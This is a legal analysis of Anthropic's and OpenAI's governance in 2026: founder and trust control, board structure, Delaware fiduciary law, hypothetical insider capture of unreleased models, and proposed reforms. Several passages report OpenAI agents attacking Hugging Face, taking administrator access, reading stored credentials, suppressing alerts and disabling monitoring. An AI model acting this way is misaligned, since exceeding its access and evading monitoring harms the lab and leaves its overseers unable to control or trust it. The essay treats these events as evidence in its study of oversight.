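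The difference could decide whether the trust can dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot do so directly, so they would have to act through the board. Four directors chosen by the trustees alone could outvote Amodei and his supporters by four to three. If the fourth had needed the founders' approval, the trust could count on only three votes, and that director would decide the outcome. Even after losing his job, Amodei could stay on the board for as long as four founders voted to keep him there.

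The trust's directors can also block some of the founders' uses of their voting power. Founder LLC's 50.1% would be enough to win a stockholder vote to give up public benefit status, unless Anthropic's charter requires a larger majority. But the board would have to propose the change first, and a board majority elected by the trust could refuse to do so.

### A controlled company

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power to elect its directors. KSL and UA.News attribute Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over the board, while The Legal 500 links it to the founders' share. If the trust is the reason, Anthropic could remain a controlled company long after the founders leave.

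A controlled company is exempt from the requirement that its nominating committee consist only of independent directors. Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Presidents ordinarily have no formal part in choosing the directors who supervise them, and Anthropic's directors also supervise her brother. If the Associated Press meant this committee, her seat is consistent with its account, but one seat does not show that the founders control the committee.

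The board has a separate committee for safety and risk, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell at the time of the October filing. Neither is a founder or an employee, so they are better placed than Daniela Amodei to question an executive's use of an unreleased model. Both run or have run large organizations, which may help them ask for the right records. KSL does not mention any power for this committee to stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

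### Can the founders overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration statement that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the LTBT.

The share classes make this plausible. Class E stock pays nothing and goes only to employees, so its only purpose is to give them votes on "certain limited matters". Anthropic is unlikely to have created a separate class for votes on routine business. The most likely use is a vote on the trust's powers, but the cover of the registration statement does not specify one. "Overrule" could mean that the founders and employees can cancel a particular decision by the trustees, change the trust's terms or end the Class T rights.

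Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would take away its special rights. The trust could use that vote to block an ordinary amendment abolishing Class T stock. A company can avoid such a vote by setting out in its charter, in advance, the conditions that will end the rights. Libnanews reports that Class T stock still has its own rules for amendment.

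Before Anthropic went public, the founders and the holders of preferred stock, the shares venture investors usually receive, could together change the trust without the trustees' consent if enough directors agreed. Preferred stock normally becomes common stock when a company goes public, so this method could hardly have survived unchanged. If Mowshowitz is right, employees now have the role the large investors once had.

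This would be a doubtful improvement. Employees depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, and many also own Class A stock, some of which they could sell from the first day of trading. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei without giving convincing reasons, Anthropic's staff might side with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman in 2023. Those who own Class A stock would also have a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees did not have.

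Employees could still be a good check on one founder acting alone. They are more likely than investors to notice misuse of a model, and many would be angry about it. An executive who had secretly used an unreleased model for a political campaign would struggle to win a public vote among his own engineers. The trust would be in more danger if all seven founders told the staff that the trustees had misunderstood the technology. The degree of danger depends on how large a majority is required and whether the directors must still agree.

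Under the 2023 design, the trustees choose their own successors. Neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the cover of the registration statement mentions a power for the founders to dismiss a trustee, which is different from a power to overrule the trust. Neil Buddy Shah still chairs the trust.

Mowshowitz also complains that the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. That may be less of a weakness than he thinks when the problem is capture. Trustees would need experts to tell them whether a model was dangerous, but a former judge like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar can recognize when an executive is using company property for himself.

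Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its stock. Even if the Class T share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to KSL. Those provisions would give the new owner less freedom than at an ordinary company. But the new owner would choose the directors, and a duty to balance several interests leaves them a lot of discretion.

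### As the founders leave

The founders' control has no expiry date, but it ends when too few of them remain. Until then, the number of founders needed for a majority falls as they leave, from three when five remain to two when three remain. If the Amodei siblings were among the last three, the two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Libnanews reports that the process of ending Class F begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The company takes back the share 450 days later and pays nothing for it. If the fifth of the seven founders left on January 1, 2030, the share could remain in place until late June 2031. If it kept its full vote during that time, one or two people would control most stockholder decisions for nearly 18 months.

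Because the share earns nothing and the company buys it back for nothing, a founder cannot profit by holding on to it. The rules also appear to prevent founders from leaving their power to their heirs, something Musk reportedly considered when he sought control of OpenAI in 2017. However, Anthropic wrote that the seven will "initially" be the only members of Founder LLC, so others may be admitted later.

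Once Class F has gone, Class A stockholders will choose the directors whom the trust does not elect. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, and one group will come up for election each year, for a three-year term. Companies used to adopt this arrangement, called a staggered board, to discourage hostile takeovers. If the trust had also lost its rights, a hostile buyer who owned most of the Class A stock could replace only two or three of the seven directors at the first annual meeting, and would have to wait for the second to win a majority.

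The wait would give honest directors time to resist him, but it would also protect bad directors. Delaware law generally lets stockholders remove members of a staggered board early only for cause, such as serious misconduct. If a future chief executive filled the board with friends, stockholders who merely distrusted them would probably have to wait too.

### Anthropic's case for founder control

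Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, presents the arrangement as a way to serve the public good and protect the company's leaders from market forces. They do need some protection. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and investors will want the revenue to pay for them. If a model needed six more months of testing and the share price fell by a third, directors who insisted on waiting could lose their seats at most listed companies. Anthropic's directors would keep theirs if the founders and trustees supported them.

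On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure AI systems were safe and under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The new structure makes it easier for him to keep that promise, but also harder for stockholders to stop him if he changes his mind.

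The founders can point to their record. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would be worth about $113 billion at the offering price. They also share power among themselves, while The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in Musk.

The pledge weakens one motive for capture, because a founder who gives away most of his wealth has less reason to steal money. It does not reduce his votes, and it does not deter an insider who wants political influence or is sure that he should decide how AI is used. Spreading the vote among seven people helps more with that problem, because a founder who wanted to sell the company to a political ally would have to convince at least three others.

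The seven founders are not independent of one another, as good directors are supposed to be. They have worked closely for years, their fortunes depend on the same company, and two are siblings. Their shared beliefs make them less likely to enrich themselves at Anthropic's expense, but also more likely to agree that its most powerful systems are safest under their own control, in which case their private vote would not restrain any of them.

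Some founders also have a long history of ignoring other stockholders. The Reuters report mentions Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. With more voting power, these stockholders might have forced Meta's managers to face the problem earlier, though they would not have prevented every harm, since stockholders often put profit first. Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other stockholders, and that the structure will make it harder for stockholders to remove directors.

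Anthropic's argument for founder control is strongest when applied to outsiders. That control will help the company resist an impatient fund or a hostile buyer, and no outsider can now take it over by buying shares. The trust provides the protection against the founders themselves, and the value of that protection depends on the fourth seat and the override.

### Suing a listed company

Listing gave ordinary stockholders one new power. They can now sue over the balancing duty if they hold $2 million of stock, even if that is less than a 2% stake.

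Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when it was still private, so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. At the offering price, 2% of the outstanding shares would be worth about $22 billion, so a founder with $20 billion of stock could not have sued alone under a 2% threshold. (Counting stock options and similar rights, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion and 2% would be $30 billion, but the statute refers to outstanding shares.) Since November 19, anyone with $2 million of stock has met the threshold, which takes 24,097 shares at $83 each.

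Thousands of investment funds and many of Anthropic's early employees can afford that. The employees matter most, because they may know things that no fund could find out. An engineer with enough stock who learned that the board was ignoring an executive's misuse of a model could sue the directors without having to persuade the trustees or an attorney general to act.

The engineer would still face the difficulties that defeated the stockholders in *Drakes Landing*. Even before those difficulties arise, a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally ask its directors to bring the case, or show that most of them could not consider the request impartially. Four of Anthropic's seven directors hold seats filled by a trust with no financial stake in the company. A judge would probably presume that those four could be impartial, and might dismiss the case before the engineer's lawyers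 had seen any internal documents.

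## How the law of December 2026 would meet four attempts at capture

If a stockholder such as the engineer with Anthropic shares suspects an executive of misusing a model, they have to rely mainly on Delaware's general corporate law. That law limits what insiders may do with company property and secrets, requires directors to watch for wrongdoing, and lets stockholders see some company records. The four hypothetical cases below show how this law and each lab's own rules would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic.

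### Company property and company secrets

In the 1940s Thomas Kennedy was "confidential secretary" to a director of Cities Service, an oil and gas company. He allegedly learned that the company was about to buy its own shares, bought some for himself first and sold them at a profit. A stockholder sued. According to the law firm Potter Anderson (2014), *Brophy v. Cities Service* (1949) was the first case in which Delaware's Court of Chancery treated insider trading as a breach of fiduciary duty. Kennedy was neither a director nor an officer, but the court held that his position of trust was enough to create such a duty. An engineer with privileged access to an unreleased model could be in a similar position.

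An insider can break the *Brophy* rule without harming the company. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected a lower court's requirement to prove harm in 2011 (Delaware Litigation, *Supreme Court Rejects the Requirement of Actual Harm in Brophy Claim*, 2011). Justia's summary of the ruling traces the rule to the law of restitution, which is based on what the wrongdoer gained. Suppose an executive's private fund uses an unreleased model to make $200 million, and the computing time cost the lab $1 million. Compensation for the lab's loss would be $1 million, but under *Brophy* a court could take the whole $200 million.

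The rule may not extend that far, however. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement as Insider Trading Remedy* (2011), the plaintiff must show that the fiduciary had "material, nonpublic company information" and traded because of it. A wheat price forecast from the company's model might not be information about the company. And an executive who used the model to help a candidate would not have traded.

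A plaintiff could then turn to the law of agency, which forbids employees at every level to use their employer's property for their own purposes. The plaintiff would not have to show a trade or a loss. If there is no profit to recover, the most useful remedy is a court order to stop the misuse.

### The duty to monitor

Directors who took no part in the misuse can still be liable if they made no effort to detect it. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious wrongdoing. Under later rulings, directors breach this duty if they set up no system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so the company's charter cannot excuse them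 from paying damages.

Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, because directors can usually defend themselves by showing that they had an oversight system, even a weak one. In 2019, however, Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, on which the whole business depended.

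OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees made up of directors, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that directors ignored warnings. Warnings that reached only staff would not be enough. *Not For Private Gain* quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted after the Hugging Face attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while", but a court would want to know whether any director had heard about those incidents.

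The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have a similar duty within the areas they manage. A head of security who kept quiet about a colleague's misuse could therefore be liable even if the directors did not know about it. Courts have mostly applied the duty to illegal conduct, so it would be less useful against a political campaign that broke no law.

### Records and emergency orders

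Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they already have some evidence of. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, they can go to court. But the legislature narrowed the right in 2025, and stockholders now get mainly formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received. To get much more, they must prove a compelling need. If an insider hid his use of a model from the board, the board's papers would not mention it.

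A director can inspect any record reasonably related to his duties, which could include logs of who ran a model. One independent director at Anthropic could therefore find out more than a fund that holds $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are not directors of the company that keeps the logs, so they would have to ask for the logs through the nonprofit.

Judges can act quickly once someone brings them evidence. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are for a few days or weeks. In Delaware, the plaintiff needs a plausible claim and a threat of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair later. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side. A California judge can grant such an order on a day's notice. To get a preliminary injunction, which can last until trial, the plaintiff generally must show that he will probably win.

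Someone trying to stop the secret use of a powerful model would have a stronger claim of irreparable harm than Musk had in 2025, because no court can undo an election or restore a rival's lost lead.

### An exclusive deal for a private venture

Suppose a lab's chief executive owns 40% of a drug company and gives it sole use of an unreleased model for six months. He would breach his duty of loyalty by using the lab's property for his own benefit, unless disinterested directors had approved the deal or he could prove it was fair. Within days, a judge could order the drug company to stop using the model, because nobody could later take back what its scientists had learned. After a trial, the court could make him hand over his profits, or perhaps his shares, as the candy company's president had to in *Guth v. Loft*.

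Someone at the lab would first have to notice the arrangement, most likely the engineers who set up the drug company's access or the finance staff who see that it isn't paying. If they told an independent director, the director could demand the records and ask the board to end the arrangement.

Stockholders of either lab could sue on its behalf. Anthropic's stockholders would not need to hold $2 million of stock to sue over disloyalty, because that minimum applies to suits that enforce the balancing duty. The LTBT holds a share in Anthropic, so it could presumably sue as a stockholder. The attorneys general could sue under charity law only in OpenAI's case, for the damage to the nonprofit's largest asset.

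Removing the chief executive would be harder than stopping the deal. A majority of Anthropic's seven directors could normally dismiss him, though four founders could keep him on the board. At OpenAI Group, three friendly nonemployee directors could block his dismissal unless the nonprofit replaced them.

His best defense would be that the arrangement was a research partnership. Labs often let outsiders test models before release, and a drug company could provide useful results. That would explain why his company had early access, but not why it was the only one that did. Judges have dealt with this kind of conflict for a century, and he would probably lose if the arrangement had not been properly approved.

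### Political influence with the board's approval

Suppose a lab's executives want a friendlier government. They tell the board that an unreleased model could plan better political campaigns than any consultant, and the directors agree to use it to help candidates who support the lab. Nobody takes any money, and the executives hide nothing from the board.

Companies routinely try to influence politics. OpenAI increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold in 2024, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The business judgment rule would protect a decision to lobby more effectively, and Anthropic's directors could add that their balancing duty lets them consider the public's interest in good AI policy.

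A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the company had broken election law. Federal law bars companies from contributing to candidates for federal office, and free services count as contributions, but companies may spend money independently of the candidates. Delaware law does not protect directors who knowingly have a company break the law. The directors would risk liability if they had lent the model to a campaign, but would probably be safe if the lab had used it to write its own advertisements.

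OpenAI's opponents could also argue that the campaign is a safety issue, in which case the mission-only rule would forbid directors to favor their political friends. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawyer could quote this to show that OpenAI itself regards concentrated power as a safety problem. An attorney general who could prove a clear threat to the nonprofit's purpose could also invoke the special duty from the Kirby case.

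Proving that would be difficult if the lab's influence grew slowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how labs use their own models, describes companies that advise governments through "oracular" internal systems and gradually displace democratic institutions. A judge might never be able to identify a single decision as a seizure of power.

Outsiders would probably learn of the campaign only if a dissenting director or an employee spoke up. Kolter could also object, since he can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings. Anthropic's trustees would have the quickest remedy, because they could remove the directors they elect without going to court, but they might not want to if they shared the executives' politics.

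A judge would be wary of issuing an emergency order, because the First Amendment protects companies' political speech. An elected attorney general who tried to silence a company that opposed his party would also look partisan, even if he were right about the danger.

### Friendly overseers

A chief executive might spend two years helping his friends into each vacancy among the people who oversee him, then ask for private use of a model. At Anthropic, he would need three of the five trustees when every seat is filled. Trustees serve one-year terms, so he could reach that number within a year. At OpenAI's nonprofit, he would need six of the eleven directors, who elect one another.

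He would argue that every appointment followed the rules. Delaware courts can still undo a lawful step that directors take for an unfair purpose. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), a company's managers moved its annual meeting to an earlier date to hamper rivals who wanted their seats, and the state's Supreme Court restored the original date. But those rivals were stockholders with votes to protect, and OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholders. In the Kirby case, the same court refused to undo appointments that had not harmed the charity financially.

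The attorneys general might get no advance notice. California's right to 21 days' notice does not cover new directors at the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained a broader promise of notice before "significant changes in corporate governance". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, could argue that a new majority on the nonprofit's board is such a change, and OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to rules, not people. If the chief executive won over the existing directors instead of replacing them, OpenAI would have no change to report.

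A director who thought she had lost her seat unlawfully could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds it. These cases move fast, and the judge often starts by barring the company from doing anything unusual until he rules. But a director who retires willingly has no reason to sue, and her former colleagues need not tell her their plans. An attorney general could ask a court to remove disloyal directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. At Anthropic, only the company and certain long-standing stockholders have a known right to enforce the trust agreement.

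Once his friends were in place, the chief executive could get their approval for whatever he did next. Delaware's 2025 amendment gives such approval more weight at a listed company like Anthropic. If the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, a court must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party. A plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to rebut that presumption. Evidence that the director admires the chief executive would hardly be enough, so this attempt would be the hardest of the four to stop by law.

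### Secret use by a few employees

Three engineers who ran an unreleased model for their own benefit and passed off the work as research would breach the duty of loyalty that all employees owe and, almost certainly, their confidentiality agreements. If they traded on the lab's secrets, a court could also take their profits under *Brophy*.

It is less clear that they would be committing a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a license-plate database for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not violated the main federal law against computer intrusion, because his job allowed him to use the database. Engineers whose job is to run the model could make the same argument. California has a broader law against using computer services without permission, though it excuses some minor use by employees. Copying the model would be much more serious, because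 its weights are a trade secret.

The lab could stop them without going to court. Its security staff could cut off their access in minutes, and the lab could dismiss them the same day. If they had taken anything, a judge could order them not to use it.

But the security staff would have to notice. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI has acknowledged that its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning was not running on those tests. Engineers would probably know more than the agents did about what the lab was monitoring.

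The nonprofit and the LTBT add little protection here, because they choose directors, and directors seldom know who is running a model at a given time. The lab would also be slower to investigate if the engineers were secretly working for the chief executive, since the security staff ultimately answer to him.

| Attempt | Duty breached | Who has to notice | Who could act | Quickest court order | Likely defense |
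|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deal for a private venture | Loyalty | Engineers and finance staff | Independent directors and stockholders; at OpenAI, also the nonprofit and attorneys general | Restraining order within days | Fair research partnership |
| Political use with the board's approval | Possibly none; at OpenAI, perhaps the mission-only rule or special duty | A dissenting director, Kolter or staff | Anthropic's trustees; OpenAI's nonprofit and attorneys general | Preliminary injunction, but unlikely | Ordinary lobbying and free speech |
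| Friendly overseers | Loyalty, if the purpose was improper | Departing directors or trustees | An ousted director; attorneys general at OpenAI; some stockholders at Anthropic | Order preserving the status quo, if someone contests a seat | Every appointment followed the rules |
| Secret use by employees | Loyalty and confidentiality | Security staff | The lab itself | Restraining order within days | Authorized research |

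### How fast the law moves

In 2023 Altman returned to his job five days after his dismissal, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Legal action has taken far longer. On December 6, 2024, California's attorney general wrote to ask OpenAI how it would protect its charitable assets and gave it until January 8 to answer, according to KPBS. They reached an agreement in late October 2025. Musk waited almost 21 months for his trial, and California took about four months to sue over the Hugging Face attack.

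Courts have not always ruled quickly on urgent requests either. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled when Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* appeared in November. OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models, which may have made the request seem less urgent.

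Courts would probably act faster in a clear case of capture than these examples suggest. Bonta and Jennings chose to negotiate for most of 2025, and Florida wants to restrict a company's whole research program. A plaintiff with proof that one executive was misusing one model would be asking for much less. Suppose the misuse began on March 1, a colleague noticed on April 15, the lab's lawyers confirmed it on May 1 and a judge stopped it on May 4. The misuse would have lasted 64 days, of which the court took three.

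OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trustees can remove directors even faster, because they don't need a judge. If the nonprofit didn't act, an attorney general still could. In Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, Jennings describes her office as "not shy to go into the courtroom", but she would need someone to bring her the evidence.

### Proposed repairs

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) argued that coverage of Altman's dismissal had focused on "the wrong actor", and that the nonprofit and its charitable purpose mattered more than Altman. Rose Chan Loui later wrote that a nonprofit's purpose is a binding commitment to the public. Several proposed repairs would help the overseers discover when an insider is breaking that commitment.

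One option is to give the overseers their own staff. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose the SSC's budget and staff size, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. Fifty investigators at $1 million each would cost the nonprofit $50 million a year, or about 0.03% of its assets at the end of 2025. In a law journal article, Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, but a legal requirement would stop their directors from abolishing them.

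Every investigator would be one more person who could leak the lab's secrets or misuse its models. Investigators who had never built a model might depend on the company's engineers to explain what they found. Both are good reasons to keep the team small and choose it carefully, but a committee of part-time directors with no staff would be less able to question anyone.

Investigators would also need to know which models to ask about, so another proposal would require labs to report their internal use of new models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats misuse by insiders and harm that models cause autonomously as the two main threats from such models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI recognize both in their safety frameworks.

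California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so the summaries need not cover an executive's political use of a model. A broader rule would require a lab to notify the SSC or the LTBT whenever it began using a significantly more capable model.

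A dishonest executive might not send the notice, but that would itself be a breach, and a court could act on it without deciding what the model was worth. A more practical objection is that labs run many experimental versions, so the overseers could receive more notices than they could review. Limiting the rule to models above a certain level of capability would help, but it would lead to disputes over which models qualify.

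Logging executives' use of unreleased models would be easier to introduce than either of these changes. The lab would record the time and stated purpose of each use. The records would also protect an honest executive against a false accusation. However, they would contain commercial secrets, and an executive could avoid being logged by asking a subordinate to run the model. OpenAI's agents have suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, the Associated Press reported, so the overseers would need to keep their own copy of the logs, and someone would have to read them.

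Wholly separate boards would do more to guard against friendly overseers. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz argued in Bloomberg Law that the law required OpenAI's nonprofit to become independent of the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that critics of the shared board point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and has a fully independent board. In late 2025 that foundation used its votes to replace much of the company's board, which shows that a separate overseer can act. But the foundation's chairman then took charge of the company's board as well.

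The best argument for shared directors is that they see the company's papers every month and know more than outsiders. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warned that choosing a company's directors does not guarantee that they will put the public before profit, a weakness that separation leaves in place. Anthropic's trustees are already separate from its board, but they still depend on its staff for information. Separate boards would therefore be most useful if they also had their own staff and mandatory notice.

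Reclassifying OpenAI's nonprofit as a private foundation would be a poor substitute. The strict tax rules on insiders' dealings would then apply, but so would the limit on business holdings that forced the Kirbys to sell, and the nonprofit might have to give up the stake through which it controls the company. Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity.

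The last proposal is to let more people sue. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, call it "imperative that some government authority remain alert". If none does, charity law offers few alternatives. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit his agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial. The coalition had no clear right to bring the case itself.

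Some advocacy groups have turned to consumer law instead. In November 2026 Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies under California's unfair competition law to stop them from developing more advanced models. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger from AI. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that such a loss can give an organization standing to sue. But the lawsuit concerns the danger AI poses to the public, and a suit like it would be an awkward way to pursue an executive who had betrayed his own lab.

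The main objection to wider standing, which Chancellor Marvel raised in the Howard Hughes case, is that a charity could spend its time and money on lawsuits. Competitors would also be tempted to sue, as Musk did. A narrower reform would let only people likely to have direct knowledge sue, such as employees and former directors, and would give the attorney general the first chance to act. Delaware would have to amend its law on public benefit corporations for the reform to cover Anthropic. Bonta could start at OpenAI without new legislation, because California already lets him authorize someone else to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He would do better to authorize an engineer who had seen the misuse than the owner of a rival lab.
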